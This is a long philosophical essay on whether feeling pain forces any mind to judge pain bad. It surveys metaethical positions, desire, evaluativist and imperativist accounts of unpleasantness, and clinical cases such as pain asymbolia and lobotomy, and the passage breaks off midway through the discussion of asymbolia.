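# Does Feeling Pain Force Any Mind to Judge It Bad?

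## What the question asks

In ethics, pain is the usual first example of something bad in itself. Hedonists from Epicurus to John Stuart Mill built theories on that assumption, and many philosophers who reject hedonism share it. Some philosophers go further and hold that the badness of pain is so plain in the feeling itself that any mind able to feel pain and think clearly would judge it bad. Whether they are right is a question for the philosophy of mind as much as for ethics.

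Suppose someone puts a hand on a stove without knowing it is hot. They feel a searing pain in the palm, jerk the hand back, swear, and a moment later think that this is awful. In his novel *Lila* (1991), Robert Pirsig used a similar example to argue that value is the least mistakable thing in experience. He claimed that a person "of any philosophic persuasion" who sits on a hot stove would verify at once, without argument, that the situation is bad. For Pirsig, this low value comes before the swearing and is the experience itself, prior to any judgment about it.

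The passage is persuasive partly because it treats several claims as one. Nobody on a hot stove can fail to notice the pain, but it is a separate claim that everyone who thinks about the pain must agree on its value.

### Five claims about a burned hand

About the hand on the stove, someone might hold that:

1. the burn feels bad;
2. the burn is bad for the person who has it, at least as far as it goes;
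3. any capable mind that had the burn would judge it bad;
4. that judgment would move the mind to do something about it;
5. the mind would extend the same judgment to anyone else's burn.

An experience feels bad when it has negative valence, or unpleasantness, which most pain has in common with nausea, fear and grief. Negative valence belongs, on the face of it, to the phenomenal character of the experience: what it is like for the one who has it. (Philosophers disagree about what makes an experience unpleasant.)

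"Bad" is harder to define. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote of a "reason-implying" sense of the word. Secular Frontier's *The sense in which pain is objectively bad* (2018) explains that something is bad in this sense when there are reasons to avoid it or to want it not to occur. Other reasons can count against these. The pain of the burn makes a person pull their hand off the stove before the damage gets worse, and people who cannot feel pain tend to injure themselves badly. So the claim is only that the pain of the burn is pro tanto bad, meaning bad as far as it goes, even if something good outweighs it.

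The claim is also about the pain itself, not its effects. Mitchell, in *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?*, imagines a torturer drilling into a victim's tooth. The drilling ruins the tooth, terrifies the victim, and may leave him traumatized for years. All of this is bad for him, but it is separate from the pain, and we can still ask whether the pain was bad for him too. Someone who answers yes thinks the pain was intrinsically bad, meaning bad in itself and not because of its effects. Swenson (2006) opens *Pain and Value* with the sentence "If anything is intrinsically bad, pain is", and thinks that even a sceptic should accept it. A sceptic can accept it because it leaves open whether anything is intrinsically bad.

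It is possible to accept any of the five claims and stop there.

A nihilist, who thinks that nothing is good or bad, distinguishes feeling bad from being bad. Carlsmith's *Against meta-ethical hedonism* includes a dialogue about pleasure between a nihilist and a hedonist, and much the same argument applies to pain. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good, and even that he could hardly be wrong about how it feels. The hedonist concludes that the nihilist therefore cannot be wrong that pleasure is good. The nihilist answers that he said only that it feels good, and that he meant this as a description. If he burned his hand on a stove, he would yell like anyone else. Afterwards he would report that the burn felt horrible but that nothing bad, in the reason-implying sense, had happened.

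Even if the nihilist is wrong and the burn really is bad for the person who has it, some capable minds may not notice. In *The Axiology of Pain and Pleasure*, LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield (2023) accept that pain hurts but deny that it is intrinsically bad. They think its value depends entirely on the circumstances. Pain is good when it helps someone attend to an injury, which would seem to cover the stove, and bad when it keeps someone from doing what is right. In some cases, they think, an unpleasant pain is not bad at all. Both of them presumably know what a burn feels like, so if burns are intrinsically bad, two people who were well placed to notice this have concluded otherwise.

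The stove is a poor test of the step from judgment to action, because people pull their hand away before they have judged anything. A better test is a case in which any action would have to come from the judgment. In *Facts & Values* (2024), the writer Sam Harris supposes that he believes being a vegetarian would make him a better person and the world slightly better, and that he lacks the motivation to give up meat. He also wants to lose ten pounds and knows how, but wants ice cream every day. These are cases of too little motivation or of a rival desire. A person who sincerely said "this will be agony, and that is bad" and felt no motivation at all to prevent it would be stranger. Philosophers who think that moral judgment always brings some motivation can accept Harris's cases, but they have to say that the stranger person is insincere, irrational or impossible.

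The last case is an egoist who judges her own burn bad and tries to avoid another. When a stranger burns his hand, she agrees that this is bad for him, meaning that it makes his life go worse. But she denies that it is bad impersonally, in the sense that everyone, including her, has a reason to prevent it. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, a philosopher who defends a form of hedonism, considers this egoist in her *Precis of The Feeling of Value*. Rawlette argues that the egoist is mistaken, but does not suggest that the egoist has failed to feel her own pain.

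Some authors think that one or other of these gaps does not exist. In her doctoral dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (Hewitt, 2008), Rawlette argues that intrinsic badness just is a felt quality common to all negative experiences. If so, there is no gap between feeling bad and being intrinsically bad. In *The Truth that Pain is Bad*, a chapter of his book *Compassionate Moral Realism* (2018), Colin Marshall defends the principle that anything that would arouse aversion in every subject in touch with it is objectively bad. His reasoning need not involve a subject's considered judgment about its pain.

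### What "force" could mean

The claim that pain forces a judgment on whoever feels it may mean that the alternative is inconceivable. A mind that felt the burn, thought clearly and failed to judge it bad would then be a contradiction, like a round square. Harris defends a claim this strong, but about a more extreme case. He thinks there is "no place to stand" from which one could coherently doubt that the worst possible misery for everyone is bad, and that a person can only pretend to doubt it. Someone could fully accept this and still wonder whether a mind that burned its palm on a stove would have to judge that pain bad.

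Rawlette comes closer to the ordinary case. She thinks it incoherent to call unpleasant feelings intrinsically good in every way. If someone sincerely said this, she would start to wonder whether they used "unpleasant" for the same feelings as everyone else. She has the same suspicion about people who see no sense in which pleasure is intrinsically good, including Carlsmith's nihilist. A philosopher who agrees with her has to explain away everyone who appears to disagree, and must support, in each case, the claim that the person means something else by the word.

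A more modest claim is that a mind which fails to judge the burn bad has made a rational mistake. People often add up figures wrongly, and that doesn't make arithmetic optional. On this reading a dissenter is conceivable, but pointing to one doesn't refute the claim until someone shows that the dissenter reasoned well. The defender, in turn, must say what kind of mistake the dissenter has made. He might have contradicted himself, he might have forgotten or never attended to what the burn was like, or he might remember it vividly but fail to see a reason that it gives him. Logic alone could establish only the contradiction.

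The claim may instead be only that nearly everyone who feels pain judges it bad. This is a psychological claim that a few exceptions would not refute, and it could be true even if everyone who judges pain bad is mistaken. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield expect almost universal agreement that pain is bad. They explain this agreement by saying that pain and bad events occur together so regularly that people come to attribute the badness to the sensation, much as, on David Hume's account, people who see one event regularly follow another come to believe in a necessary connection between them. They also collect passages in which philosophers decline to argue that pain is bad. Mill thought that ultimate ends cannot be directly proved. The political scientist Jamie Mayerfeld, who holds that suffering is evil in itself for whoever suffers it, admits that he has no argument for this and hopes that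 enough of his readers agree.

### Which minds

"Any mind" is too broad, because it includes minds that may be unable to make the judgment. A newborn can presumably feel a burn but cannot judge it bad, if that takes a concept of badness. It would be odd to treat this as disagreement about whether pain is bad. Rawlette uses newborns to show that the badness of pain cannot consist in a conscious plan to avoid it, since they feel pain but cannot form plans. Their case also shows that an experience can feel bad, and perhaps be bad for the one who has it, without any judgment that it is bad.

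How close the baby is to judging depends on what counts as a judgment. A normative judgment is a judgment that something is good or bad, or that there is reason to do or avoid it. Hewitt uses the term broadly, to cover explicit beliefs as well as unspoken attitudes that are latent in a creature's dispositions or visible in its behaviour. On that reading, a baby that flinches from heat may already have judged the heat bad. Little then separates feeling from judgment or judgment from action, and the universal agreement these steps lead to may be no more than universal flinching. Philosophers who predict what a clear-thinking mind would agree to need the narrower sense, in which a mind can reflect on a judgment, give reasons for it and take it back.

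Adult humans feel pain and make judgments in that sense. They are the central case, and nearly all the evidence comes from them because they can report what they feel and what they think of it.

We can also imagine minds that make judgments but have never felt anything unpleasant. According to Rawlette's *Precis*, such a mind could not judge with understanding that a burn is bad, even if it had read everything ever written about burns. It might want some things and avoid others, but without any experience of pleasure or pain it would have no idea what it was for something to be bad in itself. Other accounts of the concept require less. Carlsmith mentions the proposal that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of the word, and a mind that felt nothing could presumably learn a concept of that kind by watching how people talk. Either way, such a mind lacks the feeling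 that is supposed to force the judgment, so its indifference to burns would not be evidence against the claim that pain forces a judgment on those who feel it. This matters for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

### Whether there is anything to get right

Even if every clear-thinking mind judged the burn bad, they might agree only because they are alike, so their agreement wouldn't settle whether they are right. Normative realists think that some normative judgments are true whatever anyone judges, and antirealists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the difference with a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but is worth a thousand dollars only because people value it at that. A realist about the burn thinks that its badness,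 like the diamond's being made of carbon, doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

There are three ways to disagree with moral realism. Non-cognitivists think that moral judgments are not claims that could be true or false. The philosopher A. J. Ayer held that saying "stealing money is wrong" is in effect saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. On his view, "the burn was bad" is more like swearing at the stove than reporting a fact about the burn. Error theorists think that moral judgments are claims about facts but are never true, as an atheist thinks of statements about God's love. Some antirealists accept that there are facts about good and bad but think these depend on people's attitudes, as the price of a diamond does.

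Accounts of moral realism differ on whether moral facts must be independent of human thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) treats a view as realist if it holds that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true; only some accounts also require independence. A burn's painfulness exists only in a mind, so its badness depends on a mind in that sense. Realists can accept this and still hold that the badness does not depend on what anyone *judges* about it. Some authors also require independence from everyone's attitudes. If a burn is bad only because the person who has it dislikes it, its badness meets the first requirement, since he dislikes it whatever he or anyone else concludes about its value, but not the second.

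Whether moral realism is true and whether feeling pain forces a mind to judge it bad are separate questions. An antirealist can accept that all minds that feel pain will condemn it and attribute this to how such minds are built, while a realist can hold that pain is bad even if many intelligent people will never see it. Realism and the forced judgment are also hard to combine. *Moral Anti-Realism* points out that if objective facts are the ones that do not depend on our mental activity, they are exactly the facts that everyone could get wrong, so it is hard to want morality to be objective and also want guaranteed access to it. Philosophers who think that pain is objectively bad, and that nobody who feels it can fail to know this, want both. They hope that pain is a special case because it is a fact about the mind that judges it.

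Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing badness is. Naturalists think value is part of the world that descriptive terms can capture, while non-naturalists think it is something further. "Natural" is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* considers a minimal definition, that natural facts are those known scientifically, but notes that philosophers cannot agree on which methods are scientific. Carlsmith instead draws the line between "is" and "ought". On his version, the felt quality of a burn counts as natural even if physics could never describe it, because what a burn feels like is a matter of how things are.

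A naturalist can be a realist or an antirealist. Someone who thinks that "good" means whatever a person approves of has a natural account of goodness, since approval is a psychological fact, but is an antirealist. Rawlette is a realist, and Carlsmith classes her as a naturalist. She thinks the badness of the burn is part of what the burned person feels. A non-naturalist realist agrees that the burn is bad but thinks that a complete description of it, including exactly how it feels, would leave out its badness. This kind of realist must explain how a person could learn from feeling the burn that it is bad.

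## What makes an experience unpleasant

One possible explanation is that feeling the burn already involves taking something to be bad, so a person who felt it and called it neutral would be making a judgment that conflicts with their own experience. Whether the experience includes this evaluation depends on what makes the burn unpleasant. Philosophers have four main accounts of this, and only some of them include an evaluation in the experience.

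*Pain, Pleasure, and Unpleasure* (Bain and Brady, 2014) lists three things that many philosophers expect an account of unpleasantness to explain, and notes that all three are contested. The first is that unpleasant experiences seem to have no single felt quality in common. The second is that they move people to act without help from any further desire. The third is that they are bad to have, and so give people good reason to end them.

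Accounts of pain commonly separate the sensory part, such as the searing in the palm, from whatever makes the pain unpleasant. One reason is pain asymbolia, a rare condition after brain damage in which people report pain but seem not to mind it. *More of me! Less of me!* (Barlassina and Khan Hayward, 2019) cites an apparent case of the reverse, unpleasantness without the sensory part, in a 57-year-old man whose stroke had damaged the brain areas that process bodily sensation. When researchers applied a strong laser to his left hand, he reported something "clearly unpleasant" that he wanted to avoid, but could not say what it was like or where it was. He rejected every word on a list that included "warm", "hot" and "burning".

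### A distinctive feeling

On the simplest account, unpleasantness is itself a felt quality that the pain of a burn shares with nausea and grief. A person who touches a hot stove feels both the searing and this quality.

Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, rejects the matching account of pleasure because he finds no single feeling common to everything people enjoy, from sunbathing to crossword puzzles. He also thinks the account leaves unexplained how pleasure and displeasure could be opposites. Hearing middle C on a piano feels different from hearing F sharp on a banjo, but the two experiences aren't opposites.

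Barlassina and Khan Hayward have their own explanation of unpleasantness, but they still think it feels the same in every unpleasant experience. They point out that its neural correlates are the same whatever the type of experience, and that people choose between very different options by comparing how pleasant they would be, which requires a common measure. They add that when people describe how two unpleasant experiences differ, they mention differences in things like location or complexity, never in the unpleasantness itself. The first two points are weaker than the third, since experiences could share a brain mechanism or a scale without sharing a feeling.

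The felt quality of a pain is distinct from any evaluation of it. Someone who feels a burn knows what it is like, just as someone looking at a tomato knows what red is like, and "this is bad" is a further thought. Rawlette's normative qualia are an exception, because she identifies the felt quality with badness itself.

### Wanting it to stop

On the desire view, the sensation in the palm is neutral in itself and unpleasant only because the person wants it not to be happening. Heathwood states the view most carefully: a sensation is unpleasant at a time if and only if its subject intrinsically desires, at that time and of that very sensation, that it not be occurring then.

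Each condition deals with a problem case. Heathwood cleans a cut with alcohol and wants to feel the sting, because the sting means the alcohol is working. The sting is still unpleasant, so only "intrinsic" desires, which are desires for something for its own sake, can count. As an adult, he finds a sugary cereal he loved as a child, but it tastes far too sweet. His earlier longing doesn't make the taste pleasant, so the desire has to be about the particular sensation he is having, and he has to have the desire while he feels it.

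Heathwood first applied the formula to pain but gave that up because people want a mild itch to stop, and a mild itch isn't painful. He thinks unpleasantness is the more important concept anyway. His example is Tina, a "careful" torturer who puts her victims in itchy wool sweaters, feeds them rotten food and holds their heads under water, but never causes anything that would count as pain. A moral rule against inflicting needless pain was surely meant to cover what Tina does.

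The usual objection is that the desire view gets things backwards. People want a burn to stop because it is unpleasant, and on the desire view this seems to mean that they want it to stop because they want it to stop. Heathwood can explain part of the ordinary thought. A person who keeps away from a hot stove because a burn would be unpleasant is avoiding a sensation that they know they would want to be rid of. About the desire they have during the burn, he accepts the less intuitive answer as the price of a theory that unifies very different experiences. (Masochists, who seem to want their pain, are a separate difficulty.)

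Whether a desire contains an evaluation depends on what desires are. Heathwood treats desire as basic and describes it as a mental "thumbs up". In *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* (2012), David Bain uses an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man is disposed to switch on any radio he finds off but sees nothing good in doing so. The disposition explains why his hand moves, but not why switching on radios might have seemed reasonable to him. If wanting the burn to stop were only a disposition like this, it would contain no evaluation and, Bain argues, could not explain why pulling the hand away seems reasonable.

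Quinn and several others think that to desire something is to have it seem good. On that view, wanting a burn to stop is having the impression that it would be bad for the burn to continue. This impression is very close to the judgment that pain supposedly forces on people, because it is about the pain and presents it as bad. Bain rejects this version of the view. The pain would be bad because it struck its subject as bad, so the impression could never be wrong, and he doubts that such an impression represents anything. Its infallibility might appeal to someone who thinks that pain reveals its own badness, but the impression would be infallible only because the badness depended on the subject's attitude, and some realists want a badness that doesn't.

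### Damage that seems bad

Bain himself defends evaluativism, as do Bennett Helm, Brian Cutter and Michael Tye. Evaluativists think of pain as a kind of perception. The pain of a burned palm represents damage there, much as seeing a tomato represents something red, and it is unpleasant because it also represents that damage as bad for the person. Cutter and Tye take "bad" to mean apt to interfere with the body's proper functioning, and Helm adds that the person must care about that functioning.

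Bain thinks evaluativism can explain why the same injury may hurt less in some circumstances. The anaesthetist Henry Beecher reported that soldiers wounded in the 1944 Anzio landings felt less pain than civilians with similar injuries, and suspected this was because being wounded had got them off the battlefield. An evaluativist can say that a welcome wound hurts less because it seems less bad. Later researchers doubted Beecher's explanation, since people often feel nothing for some time after ordinary injuries.

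Evaluativists hold that an unpleasant experience contains an evaluation. But an evaluation in an experience is not yet a judgment, because an appearance can persist despite evidence that would usually change a belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal, even to someone who has measured them and is certain that they are equal.

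Bain thinks the badness in pain is an appearance, so something can seem bad to a person who does not believe that it is. An amputee can feel pain in a foot that he knows is gone, and someone with a phobia can fear a spider that she knows is harmless. On this account, a person who burned a hand and declined to judge anything bad would be declining to believe an appearance. They might need a reason for that, but people often do it without any failure of logic.

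Even someone who accepted the appearance would not thereby judge the pain bad. On Bain's account, the state of the hand seems bad, so a person who believed the appearance would conclude that the damage to their palm was bad for them. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield could agree with that and still deny that the pain was intrinsically bad. Even the nihilist could agree, if "bad" means only what Cutter and Tye take it to mean, because impaired functioning is an ordinary biological fact.

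In *Is Pain Representational?*, Murat Aydede (2023) argues against the idea that pain represents damage. He imagines a runner, John, who says that he has a pain in his toe. If "pain" worked as "red" does, John's statement would be false if his toe turned out to be fine, but nobody thinks it would be. Since 2015 Aydede and Adam Shriver have collected close to three hundred questionnaires from pain scientists and clinicians, and they found no sign that any respondent equates a pain in a body part with a disturbance there. An evaluativist could reply that this evidence is about the word "pain", which may name the experience and not what the experience represents. Aydede's answer assumes that an experience represents a property only if people can learn to label the property directly from the experience. He gives some support for this assumption but leaves the full defence for elsewhere.

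### Commands

Imperativists compare unpleasantness to an order. A statement such as "Ben is closing the door" is true or false, while "Ben, close the door!" is neither, and Ben can only obey it or fail to. On this account the burn is unpleasant because part of its content is a command. Imperativists disagree about what it commands:

- For Manolo Martínez, the command is about the body. The burn directs the person to see to it that the disturbance in the hand goes away.
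- For Colin Klein, there are two mental states. One is the searing sensation, and the other is a command to have less of that sensation.
- For Barlassina and Khan Hayward, there is a single experience with two parts. One part represents a burning disturbance in the hand, and the other commands less of the whole experience, itself included. Their slogan for this is "less of me!"

Barlassina and Khan Hayward argue that commands about the body are neither necessary nor sufficient for unpleasantness. A slight itch can urge a person to scratch without feeling good or bad. In another example, Alice is depressed and spends the day in bed feeling miserable, with no urge to change anything except how she feels. They also think Martínez misdescribes toothache. He holds that once someone has booked the dentist, the continuing ache is "just spam", and that the person wants it gone because there is nothing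 more they can do about the tooth. Barlassina and Khan Hayward say their own first impulse with a toothache is to get rid of the pain.

They point out, against Klein, that a smoker can crave the feeling of smoke in the throat while having it, and still find it neutral or even unpleasant. So an urge for more of a sensation doesn't make the sensation pleasant. The stroke patient is also a problem for Klein, because he seems to have had no sensation for a second state to be about. On the reflexive version, his experience contained only the command.

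None of these commands is an evaluation. A recruit told to drop and do push-ups need not think that standing up is bad. *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* objects that if the commands aren't evaluations, it is hard to see why receiving one should be a reason to do anything. An imperativist might answer that obeying them usually protects the body. Bain then imagines an evil genius who rewires someone's brain so that injuries never hurt and a lover's harmless caresses are agony. Obeying the commands would no longer protect the body, but the person would plainly still have good reason to stop the caresses. The reflexive version fits this case better, because its command is about the experience and not the body. It explains why the person is moved to end the agony, but not why ending it would be good.

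### Why take painkillers?

In *Why Take Painkillers?* (2017), Bain turns this gap into a test for every account. If you keep asking someone why they took a painkiller, they will say that they were in pain, then that the pain was unpleasant, and finally that unpleasant pain is a bad state to be in. Bain infers that whatever unpleasant pain consists in must be bad for the subject apart from its effects (the *normative condition*) and must be able, on its own, to motivate the subject to reduce the pain (the *self-elimination condition*).

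Evaluativism seems to fail the normative condition. Hilla Jacobson raised the problem in *Killing the messenger*. If the pain of a burn is just bad news about the hand, then taking a painkiller without treating the hand looks like shooting the messenger. Believing that you are seriously ill doesn't make your situation any worse, apart from the belief's effects, and it isn't obvious why *feeling* that your hand is in a bad way should be different. Hagit Benbaji writes that the very idea of a representation that gives a reason to seek its own elimination "is suspect".

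Martínez denies that pain is bad apart from its effects. He thinks it is bad because it interferes with a person's plans by pushing a new goal up their list of priorities. Bain answers that pleasures and harmless urges interfere with plans in this way too. And a person under torture who cries "I can't stand this" is surely not complaining that their priorities have changed.

Bain's main argument against this way out is the case of Stan, who is walking barefoot on a beach, calmly awaiting a painless death that will come within minutes. He is looking forward to seeing the sun slip below the horizon. In one version of the story, he steps on a sharp stone. It hurts intensely for an instant, does no damage and doesn't upset him, but it draws his attention to his foot and he misses the end of the sunset. In the other version, a rustle in the bushes distracts him instead, and he misses the same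 moment. Bain thinks the first version is slightly worse for Stan. Since the effects are the same, the difference must lie in the unpleasantness of the pain.

The case is a good one because Stan has no future for the pain to spoil and no injury to worry about, so little besides the pain itself could make the version with the stone worse. But it relies on the reader agreeing that this version is worse. A nihilist would not agree, and someone who thinks, like LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield, that an unpleasant pain is sometimes not bad at all would not have to. The case works best against people like Martínez, who accept that pain is bad and attribute all of its badness to its effects.

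Desire theorists have a different explanation of why pain is bad, which Bain points out is really two. Suppose your mother is ill and you want her not to be. Your desire might make her illness bad for you, or the bad thing might be the combination of her illness and your desire. If it is the combination, you could fix things either by curing her or by taking a pill that stopped you caring, but most people would not see the pill as an equally good solution.

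On the combination view, the bad thing about the burn is the frustration of a desire. Bain objects that this frustration is not a feeling, whereas the bad thing about the burn is surely how it feels. A desire is frustrated whenever things are not as the person wants, even if the person is unconscious.

The other explanation is that the unwanted sensation itself is bad. Bain thinks this identifies the wrong thing, because people want to be rid of the unpleasantness rather than the sensation. Suppose someone howls "I want the pain to stop" and gets morphine, which sometimes leaves the pain but takes away its unpleasantness. They would say they had got what they wanted. If a drug instead replaced the pain with an equally unpleasant itch, they would complain that nobody had understood them. A desire theorist could explain the complaint by saying that the person now wants the itch to stop. The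 morphine case is harder to explain, because on the desire view the drug removes the desire without satisfying it.

Jacobson, Aydede and Matthew Fulkerson hold a version on which the desire is about the body, and the person wants the damage not to be there. Bain objects that pain can be illusory. If a nerve disorder causes agony in a perfectly healthy foot, the desire for the foot to be undamaged is satisfied, but the pain is no less bad. Nor does it help to say that the desire seems frustrated. Bain imagines Linda, who strongly desires not to be looking at unequal parallel lines and is looking at the Müller-Lyer figure, which she knows is an illusion. The lines look unequal, so her desire seems frustrated, but nothing need be bad for her. Bain thinks the view can be repaired by saying that the experience represents the damage as unwanted, or as bad for the person, but this repair turns the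 view into evaluativism.

Bain then offers evaluativists two ways to meet the normative condition. On the first, the pain of a burn is unpleasant because it represents the damage as bad, and the unpleasantness is bad for the person because they want not to have it. Its badness then depends on that desire and not on its effects. Bain tests this proposal with an imaginary person, Coolman, who is in intense, unpleasant pain and, after thinking about it, has no desire for the unpleasantness to stop. The proposal implies that Coolman's pain isn't even slightly bad for him in itself. Bain finds that hard to accept and is inclined to call Coolman irrational. Cutter and Tye reply that Coolman is malfunctioning, not irrational, because minds that work properly form such desires spontaneously, and evolution favoured those that did.

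This disagreement matters for the claim that pain forces a judgment. On Bain's view, a mind that felt the burn and did not mind it would be making a rational mistake, while on Cutter and Tye's, it would be malfunctioning but could still think clearly.

Bain prefers the other way, on which perceiving one's body to be in a bad state is bad in itself, whatever one wants. He argued in his earlier paper that to grieve is for a death to strike one as awful, and that people pity the bereaved because this is itself a kind of suffering. He now adds that the unpleasantness of pain is intrinsically bad, and that this unpleasantness is the perception of a bodily state as bad, so that perception must be intrinsically bad. When asked why a *belief* with the same content isn't bad, he replies that it doesn't feel the same either. Everyone who explains what experiences are like by what they represent has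 to say why seeing red differs from judging that something is red, and Bain thinks the same explanation will cover pain.

The argument is valid, and it may well answer Bain's critics, who agree with him that pain is bad. It shows how an evaluativist can accommodate that badness. But its first premise is that pain is bad, so it gives someone who doubts this no reason to accept it.

Bain rejects the self-elimination condition. He thinks that the burn itself moves a person to get the hand off the stove, and that a separate desire not to be in unpleasant pain moves them to take a painkiller. A painkiller may end the motivation, but that doesn't show that the motivation was aimed at ending itself. As Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked, a punch in the stomach might end someone's desire for an apple, but it isn't what they wanted. Barlassina and Khan Hayward think Bain misdescribes the experience, because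 they hold that the unpleasantness of a pain is what moves people to get rid of it. If Bain is right, a mind could feel the full unpleasantness of a burn and try to save its hand, but not care whether the pain went on.

### Later work on valence

Mitchell doubts that Bain has met the normative condition. He grants that the difference between perceiving and thinking could explain why evaluative thoughts are not bad in the way that pains are, but he finds the appeal to perception problematic. In *Towards Affective-Evaluativism*, he proposes that pains have evaluative content, but that this content is not enough to make them unpleasant. The person must also be aware of their body in a special, affective way.

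Other philosophers have moved from pain to valence in general. In *Valence and Value*, Carruthers (2018) argues that only two accounts are general enough to cover moods and emotions as well as pains. The first treats valence as an intrinsic quality of experience. The second, which he favours, treats it as a nonconceptual representation of value, which a creature can have without any concept of value. On his view, the pain of a burn could represent something as bad to a newborn who cannot think that anything is bad, so this account also separates the evaluation from a judgment.

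Martínez and Barlassina (2026), who were once opponents, argue against this kind of view in *The informational profile of valence*. They argue that unpleasant states carry much more information about what a creature is going to do than about how the world is. These states also come late in the brain's processing, closer to behaviour than to sensory input. On what they consider the best theory of how mental states get their content, this makes valence a command. The argument depends on that theory, but if valence is a command, an unpleasant experience contains no evaluation for a clear-thinking mind to accept or reject, and the mind would have to supply one itself.

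*Expanding Evaluativism* (De Luca-Noronha and de Souza Campos, 2025) continues to defend evaluativism and proposes expanding it by treating valence as the evaluative component of pain. *Accounting For Tastes* (Berinstein, 2025) abandons representation altogether. It seeks to explain why perceptual pleasure and pain are themselves good and bad for those who have them, which is close to what Bain's normative condition requires.

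The table shows what each account implies about the step from feeling the burn to its being bad.

| Account | Why the burn is unpleasant | Is there an evaluation in it? | From feeling to badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive feeling | It has a felt quality common to all unpleasant experiences | No, unless the quality is badness itself | Needs a further premise that the quality is bad |
| Desire view, with desire as a disposition | The person has a disposition to make the sensation stop | No | Needs a premise that unwanted sensations, or frustrated desires, are bad |
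| Desire view, with desire as an impression of value | It strikes the person as bad that the pain should continue | Yes, of the pain | The shortest step, but the badness depends on the person's attitude |
| Evaluativism (Bain) | The damage to the hand seems bad for the person | Yes, of the hand | Needs a premise that it is bad to perceive one's body as being in a bad state |
| Imperativism about the body (Martínez) | It commands the person to get rid of the damage | No | The pain is bad only because of its effects |
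| Imperativism about a separate sensation (Klein) | A second mental state commands less of the sensation | No | Needs a separate argument that the commanded change would be good |
| Reflexive imperativism (Barlassina and Khan Hayward) | It commands less of itself | No | Explains why people try to end the pain, but not why the pain is bad |

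## People who feel pain and are not troubled by it

Bain's Coolman is an imaginary person who is in intense, unpleasant pain and has no wish for it to stop. But doctors have described real patients who say they feel pain and do not seem to mind it. If their pain is as unpleasant as other people's, they are a serious difficulty for the claim that feeling pain forces any mind to judge it bad, because they apparently have nothing against it. If it is no longer unpleasant, their indifference is no more surprising than indifference to a light touch.

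### The clinical reports

In 1928 the Austrian psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman with brain damage who hardly reacted when they pricked her, pinched her or struck her with hard objects. She never pulled her arm back with any strength, turned her body away or tried to avoid the examiner (quoted in Philip Gerrans, *Pain suffering and the self*). Schilder and Stengel named the condition pain asymbolia. Neurologists already used "asymbolia" for a failure to connect words or other signs with their meaning (Klein and Duval 2023, *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*), and Schilder and Stengel thought something similar had happened to their patient's pain.

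The condition is rare. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about thirty reported cases. The best documented are six patients whom Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988) described in *Asymbolia for pain*. All six had damage to one side of the brain, four on the left and two on the right. The damage varied in extent but always included the insular cortex, which lies in a deep fold at the side of the brain. The researchers suggested that the damage had cut the connections between the limbic system, which is important for emotion, and areas that process sensation.

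Griffith and Kind (2023), in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, describe how Berthier's team studied six patients. The team counted someone as asymbolic only if they were alert and cooperative, had no dementia, confusion or psychiatric history, and could still perceive pain. The team applied painful heat, squeezed the patients' calf muscles and Achilles tendons, bent their joints too far, and pinched and pricked their skin. They also pretended they were going to slap or punch the patients, or stick needles in their eyes. The patients flinched little or not at all. Some laughed, and none got angry with the examiners. Five of the six did nothing even when the examiners told them they were about to be hurt.

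The team also gave three of the patients increasingly strong electric shocks and asked when the shocks became painful and when they became intolerable. On average, the patients first called a shock painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. The researchers did not consider this difference significant, but with so few people it is hard to rule out some loss of sensation. The range between painful and intolerable shocks differed far more, and was more than 600 percent greater for the patients.

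Later research has made the role of the insula less certain. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that Berthier's team tested people soon after their strokes, that the damage often spread into neighbouring areas, and that nobody had replicated the result. It also reports a patient who kept an emotional awareness of pain despite extensive damage to the insula on both sides. This evidence is a problem for the proposed brain mechanism, but it does not show that the six patients felt anything other than what they described.

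### Morphine and frontal surgery

Before philosophers took up asymbolia, their usual example of pain without suffering was morphine. For a while after a dose, some patients say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Duval and Klein, in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain* (2025), have heard that such reports are common in emergency rooms, but they call this evidence anecdotal. They add that the witnesses are "very, very high on morphine", that the effect is brief, and that studying it raises ethical problems.

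Patients on the drug say "it still hurts, but I don't mind." These reports are poor evidence of what the drug has removed. The sensation may no longer be unpleasant, or it may still be unpleasant and the patient too contented to care. Only the second possibility would count against the claim that clear-thinking minds judge pain bad, and a patient in that condition is not a good example of clear thinking.

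Surgeons once used prefrontal lobotomy, which damages the frontal lobes or their connections, as a last resort for chronic pain. Some patients said afterwards that they still felt the old pain but that it no longer bothered them. Yet they reacted normally to pinpricks. In *When Pain Isn't Painful*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Bain infers that their pain was still unpleasant and that the operation had removed the anxiety that usually accompanies pain, such as worry about what is causing it or whether it will become unbearable. Klein thinks these pains had stopped being unpleasant.

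If Bain is right, lobotomy patients come close to being the counterexample. Their pain is unpleasant, and they say it does not bother them. But on his reading they mean only that they do not worry about it, and people can be calm about a pain they think is bad. Someone who is sure that a familiar headache is harmless may feel no anxiety about it and still take an aspirin. To be a counterexample, a patient would have to say that the pain felt as horrible as ever and that there was nothing bad about it. Bain reports no patient saying both. The remarks he does report are also weak evidence, because he relies on a general book about pain by Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall rather than on detailed case studies.

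### Has the unpleasantness gone?

Nikola Grahek brought asymbolia to philosophers' attention in his book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*. He compared it with the effects of morphine, lobotomy and surgery on the cingulate cortex. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he concluded that only asymbolia is a clear case in which people recognise their experience as pain but do not find it unpleasant.

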